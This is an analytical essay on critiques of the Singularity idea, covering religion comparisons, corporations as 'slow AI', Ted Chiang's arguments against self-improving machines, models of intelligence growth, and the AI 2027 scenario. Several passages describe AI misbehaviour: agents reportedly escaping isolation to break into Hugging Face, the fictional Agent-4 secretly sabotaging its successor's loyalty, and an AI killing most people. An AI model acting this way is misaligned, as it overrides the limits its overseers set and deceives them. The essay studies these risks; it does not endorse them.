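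Stross has adopted the label TESCREAL. Twenty years after *Accelerando*, he told AFP that it was what happened when bright former Christians interested in technology "reinvent religion". *We're sorry we created the Torment Nexus* (Werdmuller 2023) quotes a 2023 talk in which he apologized for his part in the rise of Silicon Valley's oligarchy. Willison (2023) quotes him as saying that its leaders "mistook a dystopia for a road map", although science-fiction writers are entertainers, not futurists. In 2011 he had thought that nobody would want to build the machine, but he now feared that rich readers wanted to build what they had found in novels like his.

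### What believers do when a date passes

The comparison with religion is useful for questions about behavior, such as how believers react when a forecast fails. The best-known study of failed prophecy, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, describes a small American flying-saucer group that expected a flood on December 21, 1954. It reports that members tried harder to win converts after the date passed. Critics of the Singularity sometimes assume that its believers would do the same. But in 2025 Thomas Kelly, working from Festinger's newly opened papers, argued that the group's leader had recanted and that the group soon dissolved. The study is therefore a poor guide to how believers react, even in groups like the one it describes.

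Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, said that people who predict a utopia always predict it will come before they die. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this idea in 2012 on 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of it. However, over a third of the forecasters put the event between 15 and 25 years ahead, and experts' dates were much like those of amateurs. One would expect a religion to keep postponing its predicted date, but one would expect the same of a hard engineering project. Few people call fusion power a religion, though its researchers have been moving their dates for decades.

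A better test of the religion charge is whether believers say beforehand what would change their minds. Vinge did so with his outer limit of 2030 and in his 2007 talk. Kurzweil has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, so others can check them. The comparison to religion would be fairer for someone who responded to each missed date only by choosing another.

### Agents or people waiting

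The phrase "rapture of the nerds" suggests people who wait to be rescued, but not all Christians have believed in waiting. Many nineteenth-century American Protestants thought that Christ would return after a long period of improvement on Earth, and they campaigned against slavery and drink partly to bring about that improvement. The doctrine of the Rapture belongs to a rival tradition, whose followers expect the world to get worse until Christ intervenes and so have less reason to reform it.

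Believers in the Singularity divide in a similar way. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky defines a Singularitarian as a "friend of the Singularity" and expects him to work for it. The document has some features of a creed, since it aims to make the community more cohesive and its members more committed. Fyodorov was also an activist, because he thought people had to raise the dead themselves. Moravec took the opposite view in a 1993 exchange that Goertzel quotes in *The Extropian Creed*, where Moravec said "It doesn't matter what people do" because they would be left behind like the second stage of a rocket.

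The futurist Jamais Cascio, whose essay Futurismic reprints in part, argued that people who expect technology to doom humanity and people who expect it to transform humanity both "tell us to give up". This applies to Moravec but hardly to the activists, whose story may instead give some people more agency than others. Interviewed in Midlane's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres criticizes beliefs that Midlane says cast powerful people in the technology industry as humanity's "heroic saviours". A founder who believes this has good reason to act, but his customers and neighbors, who hear that a few experts will decide the future, may conclude that there is nothing for them to do.

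## The claim that corporations are already runaway machines

Other critics thought founders believed the story of a runaway machine because it described their own companies. In December 2017, the science-fiction writers Ted Chiang and Charles Stross each argued that corporations were already the runaway machines people feared, Chiang in an essay for BuzzFeed and Stross in a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig.

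The argument that corporations are already runaway machines combines a psychological claim with a structural one, and either could be true without the other. The first is that executives imagine machines that pursue a goal without restraint because they behave that way themselves. The second is that companies pursue one goal even when this harms people, because markets and the law reward them for it.

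### Chiang on the strawberry picker

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, keeps redesigning itself to pick more, and destroys civilization to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang says this sounds absurd to most people, but not to technologists used to companies that operate the same way. Startup founders also hope to grow exponentially and destroy every competitor. When Uber needed more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

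Chiang thinks the strawberry picker lacks "insight", which in psychology means recognizing one's own condition. He used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to defeat humanity couldn't stop to ask whether what it was doing was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. Then he decided that corporations couldn't either. He argues that executives may have insight as individuals, but capitalism doesn't reward them for it, and they learn to defer to the market instead of judging for themselves what is good.

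He worried much more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about a superintelligent machine. He found it ironic that people wanted to make future AIs friendly when nobody had aligned Facebook's goals with the public good. He asked only that companies recognize the consequences of their behavior, and did not call for an end to capitalism.

That request fits badly with Chiang's diagnosis. If the market punishes executives who use their insight, a company that reforms alone will lose business to one that doesn't, as in Vinge's argument from competition. Chiang's reasoning better supports regulation, which would also bind the company's rivals.

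### Stross's "old, slow AI"

In the talk *Dude, you broke the future!*, Stross (2017) said that artificial intelligence arrived between 1553 and 1844, in the form of the company. Companies developed over that period, from the first English joint-stock ventures to a British act that let people register a company for a fee. In law, a company is an artificial person that can own property, make contracts and outlive its members. Stross compared its employees to the cells of a body, because the company can replace any of them, including the chief executive.

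Stross compares corporations to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that can improve itself but can't change its goal of making paperclips, and so tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into them. He thought Musk, who feared such a machine, should look at his own companies. Tesla maximized batteries, he said, and SpaceX maximized the payload it put into orbit. All companies also share the goal of bringing in revenue. Whether a company makes beer or sells life insurance, without revenue it will go bankrupt or a larger company will buy it. This is an example of what AI theorists call "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different aims will seek the same means.

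Stross's longest example is the car. Car makers, oil companies, road builders and insurers have reshaped towns and laws, and road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect. But his example also shows people bringing an industry under some control. Brakes on all four wheels were optional in the 1930s, and seat belts were not standard in the 1950s. Stross credits regulation for today's safer cars.

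He thinks such regulation often fails because industries capture their regulators or the rules come too late. Ajit Pai, who was then dismantling American rules on internet providers, had been a lawyer for Verizon, one of the largest providers. The European Union required websites to warn users about cookies in 2011, when sites already had other ways of tracking people. Europe's highest court ruled that Uber was a taxi service eight years after the company was founded.

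The novelist Cory Doctorow supported both men on Boing Boing, where he also called corporations "slow AIs". But he disagreed with Stross about what had gone wrong with the web. Stross blamed a decision in 1995 to pay for it with advertising, which gave companies a reason to maximize attention. Doctorow replied that if readers had made tiny payments instead, companies would have maximized those. He blamed financial deregulation, which he traced to the growing concentration of wealth. Stross's explanation implies that a different way of charging for websites could have prevented much of the damage, while Doctorow's implies that governments would have had to change the rules of finance.

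### Whether executives are describing themselves

Chiang rejected the idea that technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract people from their own conduct. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, who would have had the most to gain from such a distraction, was not worried about AI. Chiang thought the fears were probably genuine, and that billionaires such as Musk and Bill Gates expected a machine to stop at nothing "because that's the attitude they adopted". Doctorow agreed that executives were projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers.

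Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that he is reluctant to diagnose projection even in his own patients unless he knows them very well. He gives the example of a woman who says that her husband hates their children. An amateur therapist decides that she is the one who hates them, but the husband turns out to be abusing them. To show how easy it is to find resemblances, Alexander offers a parody in which Einstein imagined stars that pull in everything around them because he was himself a superstar who helped physics departments take other people's funding.

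Alexander's historical objection is stronger. The modern theory of AI risk came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and philosophers and scientists endorsed it before the billionaires did. In 1965, before any of the companies Chiang discusses existed, Good had raised the problem of keeping an ultraintelligent machine docile.

Projection might still explain why the idea appealed to certain executives. Testing that would require finding out whether ruthless executives fear AI more than cautious ones do. Chiang's essay contains one case that suggests otherwise. Facebook's founder wasn't worried about AI, even though the company's motto was once "Move fast and break things".

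### What the resemblance proves

Alexander accepts much of the structural claim. He says that evolution optimizes for reproduction, politics for electability and capitalism for money. Facebook's employees know that people value time with their friends away from a screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He thinks a superintelligent machine would probably also know what people value and have no incentive to act on it. He objects only to using the comparison as evidence that nobody need fear such a machine. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that doesn't show that nobody will ever build one.

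Several readers answered that Chiang was attacking capitalism and had used the fear of AI only to illustrate capitalism's dangers. That was most of his purpose, but he also wrote that a superintelligent AI "waking up" did not worry him, partly because superintelligence is so vague an idea that it could as easily mean a machine that spends all its time proving theorems. Stross's point about revenue suggests why this is not reassuring, since a theorem-proving machine could also use more computers and electricity.

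Chiang's other reason, that a really intelligent machine would have insight, conflicts with his own account of companies. If people with insight can run a company that behaves as if it had none, a machine might also understand that an action is harmful and do it anyway.

The comparison has limits, however, and most of them make companies look easier to control than the imagined machine. In 1963 the economists Richard Cyert and James March described the firm as a coalition of people who want different things and settle for results that are good enough. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. A strawberry-picking machine would have no employees to protest. Stross himself says that existing companies, unlike the paperclip maximizer, have several aims, including the wishes of whoever is in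 charge.

A government can also change which actions are profitable. Suppose a factory that makes x units earns a profit of 10x − x², and each unit does 4 worth of damage to the factory's neighbors. The factory earns most by making 5 units, for a profit of 25 and damage of 20. If the government charges it 4 for each unit, its profit becomes 6x − x². It now earns most by making 3 units, and the damage falls to 12. The owners' motives and understanding haven't changed. But their profit has fallen from 25 to 9, so it would be worth spending up to 16 on lobbyists to get rid of the charge. Stross's worry about captured regulators follows from this incentive.

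Rivals limit companies too. Stross reports that the typical life of a company on the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. But competition doesn't make the surviving companies less harmful, and a company that ignores a harm may undercut rivals that pay to prevent it.

The most important difference between corporations and self-improving machines is speed. If regulators take a year to respond to a new danger, a company that doubles in size every year will be twice as large by then, but a program that doubles its reach every month will have grown 4,096-fold. Stross, who calls corporations "slow" AIs, expected the law to cope even worse with fast ones. The history of regulating companies therefore gives only limited grounds for confidence that regulators could control a machine that could improve itself in days.

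### Markets and bureaucracies

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, had made a broader version of the structural claim seven years earlier. His post *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* identifies the Singularity with the industrial revolution, and he finds each of the signs that believers expect in the nineteenth century. His inhuman intelligences are markets and bureaucracies, which process information on a vast scale, expand into more and more of life, and treat people as disposable, including the people they consist of. Shalizi allows that they have a "drive" to expand, but rejects "agenda" and "purpose" as too anthropomorphic. He is more careful here than Stross, who talks about what "our current, actually-existing AI overlords" want. Shalizi also called his own idea "semi-crank".

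Shalizi's bureaucracies can be public as well as private, which raises the question of why Chiang and Stross single out companies. DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, cites the "body count" metrics of the Vietnam War as one warning about such systems. The American army had no shareholders, but it too pursued a number and did terrible harm to people in the process. Shalizi's dates are also open to question, because imperial China had an elaborate bureaucracy many centuries before the steam engine, although the industrial revolution made such systems much larger and faster.

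In 2023 Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell applied the idea to chatbots in an essay for *The Economist*, *Behold the AI shoggoth*. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, and people in the AI industry had adopted it as a joke about the strangeness of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Farrell and Shalizi argued that these models resemble markets and bureaucracies, which are much older. A price reduces what millions of buyers and sellers know to one number, and a language model similarly condenses an enormous amount of human writing. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi compares the models to library catalogs rather than individual minds.

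In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues call discussion of such models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". Their view fits a chatbot that summarizes documents better than it fits the AI agents that companies now sell.

### Whether to let Amazon decide

If the runaway machine is a company, owners, legislators and voters can act against it through political remedies such as antitrust cases, labor law, taxes and liability for harm. Governments have used all of these. American courts and officials broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s. That history counts against the idea that people can never restrain a powerful artificial agent once it exists.

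The comparison can also discourage political action. Stross told his audience that corporations had captured democratic institutions and that people were living on the machines' terms. Someone who believed this completely would have little reason to vote for a regulator. In Shalizi's version, there is the further problem that a regulator is itself a bureaucracy that tends to expand.

Chiang has been more hopeful. At a literary festival in Spain in July 2026, he told El Español that people can change the outcome if they worry about it enough to act (*Ted Chiang, astro de la ciencia ficción*, 2026). He also said that everything sold as AI serves to reduce people's autonomy, citing Uber drivers and Amazon warehouse workers, who now work for an algorithm.

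Chiang put the choice most sharply in *The science, the fiction, the thought*, an English interview with Gamereactor at the same festival. In older science fiction, the question was whether people should let a machine make their decisions, which Chiang finds interesting because the machine might decide better than they do. He said the question now is "Should you turn your decision-making over to Amazon?" and the answer is clearly no. He called generative AI a tool of corporate power and companies' talk of thinking machines a "smokescreen". In 2017 he had declined to call the fear of AI a deliberate distraction, so he had become more suspicious of companies' motives, at least when they promote their machines' abilities.

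His new question draws attention to whose interests a machine serves, which is easy to forget when people ask only how clever it is. The question applies better to customers than to warehouse workers, though, because Amazon decides how to run its warehouses and a worker's main alternative is to quit. For workers, the remedy would be a union or a labor law. Doctorow's 2026 book, which he discusses in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, is about such workers. He calls a person helped by a machine a "centaur" and a person driven by one a "reverse centaur". In *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, Chiang likewise told the novelist Charlie Jane Anders that it was easy to see how AI helps capital against labor and very hard to see how it helps labor against capital.

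Chiang's question also assumes that the company controls its machine. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated, and the break-in didn't increase OpenAI's power over its customers or workers. Antitrust law could split such a company into three, but each might still have agents it couldn't contain.

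## Ted Chiang's case against self-improving machines

The strawberry picker in Chiang's 2017 essay could destroy civilization only because it kept redesigning itself. In *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, published in the *New Yorker* in March 2021, Chiang disputes Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and argues that machines are unlikely ever to redesign themselves this way. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes him as saying that the idea becomes less plausible "the more we scrutinize" its assumptions. If Chiang is right, machines won't suddenly surpass people, though people could still lose control more gradually.

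### God, IQ scores and a compiler

In the eleventh century, the monk Anselm of Canterbury defined God as the greatest being anyone can conceive. He reasoned that a being that exists is greater than one that exists only in the mind, so God must exist. According to The Mac Observer, Chiang thinks the case for a singularity resembles this proof. Good's ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, better than people at designing machines, and he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But an engineer can't work out from a definition how much better the next machine will be, or how long it will take to build. Chiang's comparison is a fair objection to "unquestionably", but it is less fair to the rest of Good's argument, because Good describes what would happen if someone built such a machine and doesn't try to prove that one will exist.

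Chiang then considers believers' argument that someone with an IQ of 300 could work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350, and that person could go further still. He sees no reason to think intelligence works this way. The scores themselves are part of the problem, because IQ tests rank people against the rest of the population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 300 would be more than thirteen standard deviations above average, and no test could measure it.

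A blogger's reply, *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects that steps of 50 IQ points make self-improvement look harder than it is. A teacher with an IQ of 300 might produce a student with 301, and fifty such steps would add the same 50 points. But small steps are enough only if they don't keep shrinking. If the first step adds 50 points and each later step adds half as much as the one before, no student ever reaches 400. This part of Chiang's case therefore stands, because being clever enough to take one step doesn't guarantee the next. Believers need evidence about how the size of the steps changes and how much effort each one takes.

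His next comparison is with a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions a processor can run. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster code than the old one. They have to translate it with the old compiler first, so it runs slowly. They then use it to compile itself, and the result runs faster. If they do this again, they get the same program, because a faster compiler only applies the same rules in less time. To get better code, somebody has to think of better rules.

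This is true of compilers, but it has proved a poor guide to AI research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement doesn't require one program to rewrite itself. It can involve AI agents, people, automatic tests and many computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle help to produce the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from 2022, when researchers used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, which AI systems spend much of their time doing. A compiler could not have found this better rule by compiling itself.

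The blogger liked the compiler analogy for a more worrying reason, which the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. Someone could hide a flaw in a compiler so that it copies the flaw into every later version of itself, even if the source code looks clean. Ord similarly worries that a single AI system with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

### What the exponent decides

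A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let I be the intelligence of the best machine, on some agreed scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = cIʳ.

Here c sets the overall speed, and r measures how strongly intelligence feeds back into further improvement. With I = 1 at the start and c = 1 a year, the solution is I = (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, I = eᵗ for r = 1, and I = 1/(1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5.

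| r | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 4 | infinite | – |

When r is below 1, the machine keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is 1, each doubling takes the same time. When r is above 1, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into a finite period. After six months, the machine's levels in the three cases are still within 14 percent of one another, so a short run of data can't show which curve AI is following. Ord reaches the same conclusion for a wider class of equations.

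Nobody expects infinite intelligence, and Ord shows that the equation's prediction of it depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, engineers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. Suppose r is 1.5 and a new system arrives every three months, improving on the last at the rate the equation gives. After two years, the level is about 18 instead of infinite. Ord proves that, however much each cycle adds, intelligence can become infinite in a finite time only if the time per cycle shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this very unlikely, since better training methods take months to develop and new kinds of chip-making equipment can take decades. He finds it more plausible that progress would speed up for a while, settle into fast exponential growth and eventually level off.

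Chiang's comparison with Anselm has no bearing on r, because even a machine that fits Good's definition might improve slowly. But if each step on Chiang's ladder is harder in proportion to the ability of whoever takes it, r is below 1. The compiler is an extreme case in which improvement stops after one round.

### Intelligence knobs and a hundred years in a room

Some believers say that engineers could make a system more intelligent without fully understanding it. Chiang answers that they are assuming there are hidden "intelligence knobs" that someone only has to be clever enough to find. The blogger replied that engineers had already found one, computing power. Chiang has turned out to be wrong on this point. Since 2021, companies have made far more capable systems largely by training them with more computing power and data, and nobody fully understands the resulting networks.

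A commenter in an online discussion of *rebooting the singularity* pointed to OpenAI's own results, in which equal gains in accuracy required exponentially more computing power. So being able to increase accuracy by adding computing power doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

Chiang also imagines a program that is as capable as an average human programmer but runs a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do but one programming task. In the equation, faster hardware raises c to 100 and leaves r unchanged. If r is 0.5, the level after one year is 2,601, the same level the slower machine would reach in a century. Chiang is right that speed alone needn't cause an explosion, but everyone outside the room would face a century's progress in a single year, which would make it harder for laws to keep up.

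Speed does affect r if the machines use it to build faster machines. Ord describes a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In his model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. By the end of four years, they have completed infinitely many doublings. This corresponds to r = 2. In reality, as Ord says, faster chips have required more and more labor and money, and factories need time to make them.

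Chiang also doubts that anyone can keep optimizing a program for generality, the ability to handle every possible situation, including new ones. He says an intelligence explosion implies that there is essentially no limit to such optimization. The blogger accepts that there may be a limit but sees no reason for it to lie near the human level. Growth would stop as machines approached a limit, whatever r had been before. Language models suggest that programs can become quite general, since programs that learned to predict text can also translate, write code and answer legal questions. Ord notes, however, that much recent progress relied on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress may stall on other tasks. Nobody has yet tested how far above the human level a general system could go.

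### Chalmers and Thorstad on growth

Thorstad treats David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom as the leading philosophical defenders of the singularity hypothesis. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers argues that if people build a machine of human-level intelligence by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, they will soon extend the method to build a better machine. He argues that this machine can design a still better one, and that repeating the process leads to machines as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

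The chain depends on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, the hundredth is about 12,500 times as good as the first. If the generations are equally long, this growth is exponential (r = 1). Chalmers suspects the gains would be larger, because small differences in ability among people can lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

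Turing's example shows what talent can do at the beginning of a field, but it is little evidence of whether a hundredth generation of machines would still find important ideas at the same rate. Chalmers also says the chain continues only if nothing defeats it, a condition that many accounts of his argument omit. His list of possible defeaters includes disasters, people not wanting to build the machines, and people actively preventing it. He therefore makes a strong claim about growth but a much weaker claim about inevitability than Vinge does.

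Thorstad's best-known objection is that ideas get harder to find, which would lower r. He also expects bottlenecks. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous but can't speed up the rest, the whole project goes only ten times faster. The bottleneck in AI research may be computing power for experiments, which even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs.

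Bostrom argued for a rapid intelligence explosion partly by suggesting that the intelligence of AI systems had been doubling every eighteen months. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Thorstad answers that hardware improvements over the past fifty years have brought diminishing returns in intelligence.

But whether returns diminish depends on the scale used to measure them. In Ord's example, the official ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, which looks modest next to the exponential growth of computing power. But the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the programs have improved exponentially when measured in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, which weakens Thorstad's evidence from hardware and also makes it unclear what Chalmers means by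 a "proportionate" increase. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks doesn't depend on the scale.

### Whether many copies make a civilization

Chiang's most original claim is that recursive self-improvement does happen, but "not at the level of individuals". He thinks it happens in human civilization as a whole, where scientists build on one another's work. His example is the Manhattan Project, which needed far more than a few clever physicists. The science-fiction writer Jetse de Vries, replying in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly agreed but asked why Chiang assumed that AI would work in isolation. He said that search engines and neural networks already learned from vast numbers of people, and that researchers and AI were improving the programs together. De Vries thus accepted Chiang's principle but counted AI as part of the civilization that is improving itself.

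A more direct reply is that software, unlike people, can be copied. Once a company has trained one program that can do a researcher's job, it can run thousands of copies that specialize, criticize one another's work and share results. Such a group could be a civilization in the sense that matters for Chiang's argument.

Ord describes an economic model that shows what this reply requires. When programs become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. In this model

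r = 1 + λ − β,

where λ measures how much extra researchers add when many work at once, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes explosive if λ is larger than β. If doubling the number of researchers produces 50 percent more progress, λ is about 0.58. With β at 0.3, r is then about 1.28, but with β at 0.9 it is only 0.68. Thorstad's argument about ideas is about β, while Chiang's argument about civilization is mostly about λ.

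The commenter on *rebooting the singularity* objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI are identical. If they all have the same idea, λ is close to zero and extra copies add almost nothing. Companies can give copies different instructions and data, but nobody knows how much that makes up for not having lived different lives. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes an objection closer to Chiang's. He thinks systems can't learn to solve problems without a source of problems, which only slow, expensive work in the real world can provide. On this view, a million copies in a data center could get very good at AI research without becoming good at everything else.

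The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that hundreds of copies can organize themselves around a shared task without anyone asking them to. They cooperated more than Chiang's picture of a person alone in a room suggests, but their task was breaking into a company. No one has tested whether copies can sustain decades of science as a civilization does.

### Evidence from AI research in 2026

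AI companies have begun to measure how much of their research AI does. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that its engineers merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Recent models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to work on optimization problems, such as making training code run faster, but they often fail at complex debugging. Despite these gains, Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

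Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results. They estimate that researchers need to make training about 15 percent more efficient to raise the index by one point. Training efficiency has historically grown at about the same rate as research effort, so each further point takes about 15 percent more effort. A one-point gain offsets this only if it makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Above that threshold, which corresponds to r above 1, progress would accelerate without more people or chips.

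They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs. They call the calculation rough. It relies on what AI engineers say about their own productivity, and companies publish almost nothing about how much computing they devote to AI researchers. The authors also think the figure has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. That acceleration might still be narrow if systems became much better at improving algorithms but not much better at other work.

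In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole research project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering on two projects, but the original authors rejected both results. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried one of the projects, with a similar outcome. Two projects can't establish a general limit, but they suggest that doing the work is now easier for AI than judging what the work shows.

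In posts from 2014, the novelist Ramez Naam argued that a mind twice as intelligent would probably be more than twice as hard to create. Suppose the total work needed to reach intelligence level I is proportional to Iᵏ, and machines work at a rate proportional to their intelligence. Then r = 2 − k. If twice the intelligence takes exactly twice the work, k and r are both 1. If Naam is right, k is above 1 and r is below 1, so AI keeps improving without an intelligence explosion.

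Naam returned to the subject in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* in September 2026. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, but estimated that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. Both estimates put r below 1, but the difference between them matters a good deal for judging how much time is left. Naam said he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

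One of Chiang's arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. A later METR report on Anthropic's internal research has weakened it. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith quotes METR's guess that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. That figure is a share of the acceleration, not of all the research. If the pace had doubled from 100 to 200, AI would account for 80 of the extra 100, or 40 percent of all progress. METR used Anthropic's own capability index and private data, so outsiders can't check the result. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse says Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025, which would make its September finding out of date.

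The report changed some forecasts quickly. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now considers an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. But a faster pace doesn't by itself show that r is above 1, because companies have also been adding chips and researchers, and a one-off rise in c would also produce a doubling.

Chiang's title is now wrong if it means that computers can't help make computers smarter. Nobody has shown that they can keep doing so without people, or that each improvement would speed up the next enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Smith is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be far beyond people in most respects by 2040 either way. The answer matters more if people want to control the pace, because slower cycles of improvement give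 governments more time to act. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report how long each cycle takes, or even limit how much capabilities may increase in a month.

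## The AI 2027 scenario and its critics in the social sciences

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a story, told date by date, in which governments have almost no time to act. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, released it on April 3, 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who had criticized Chiang's essay on corporations, volunteered to rewrite the group's material "in an engaging style", according to the story's website. Social scientists who criticize stories of this kind mostly object to how little the people in them do, rather than to how the machines are portrayed.

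### How the authors built the story

AI 2027 went through many drafts. Its writers started each one from the present and repeatedly asked "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They scrapped each draft and started again until they had a version they found plausible. For 2025 and 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The writers are much less sure about 2027, when AI begins to transform AI research, and think events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

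AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. In the story, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 50 in September, when OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 4 only roughly doubles the overall pace.

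By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. An older AI system finds signs of sabotage, and a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The story splits in October, when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

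In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which wins the trust of officials and the military. In 2030, an AI designed jointly by the American and Chinese systems kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut off Agent-4 and build systems whose reasoning they can read. The two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, though the Chinese one is secretly betraying its government. Most people end up living comfortably on a basic income.

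Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) compares the scenario to a "choose your own adventure" book. Readers can choose an ending, but within the story only ten people vote, and the outcome changes if two of them switch sides.

### Who gets to decide

| Who | What they decide or attempt |
|---|---|
| The president | Decides against nationalizing OpenBrain. Rejects a Chinese offer of a pause in the race ending, and merges rival companies' projects into OpenBrain in the slowdown ending |
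| OpenBrain's leaders | Keep their best systems secret and put them to work on AI research |
| The Oversight Committee | Decides whether to keep using Agent-4, and later who may use the AIs and for what |
| China's leaders | Centralize AI research, steal Agent-2 and seek a treaty |
| OpenBrain's staff | Protest, which deters the White House from replacing the chief executive |
| The whistleblower | Tells the public about Agent-4 |
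| Rival American companies | Ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, too late |
| Congress | Issues subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, pays some displaced workers |
| Foreign governments | Demand a pause at summits |
| The public | Holds a protest of 10,000 people in Washington in late 2026, and elects the vice president as president in the slowdown ending |
| The AI systems | Design their successors and settle the treaty |

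In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that only the executive branch can stop the company OpenBrain, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed.

The story doesn't support the inevitability claim, since people stop Agent-4 in one ending. But nearly everyone outside the committee can affect the outcome only by putting pressure on it or on the president. In the slowdown ending, "immense public pressure" helps turn the vote. The public is just as angry in the race ending, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why its anger fails there.

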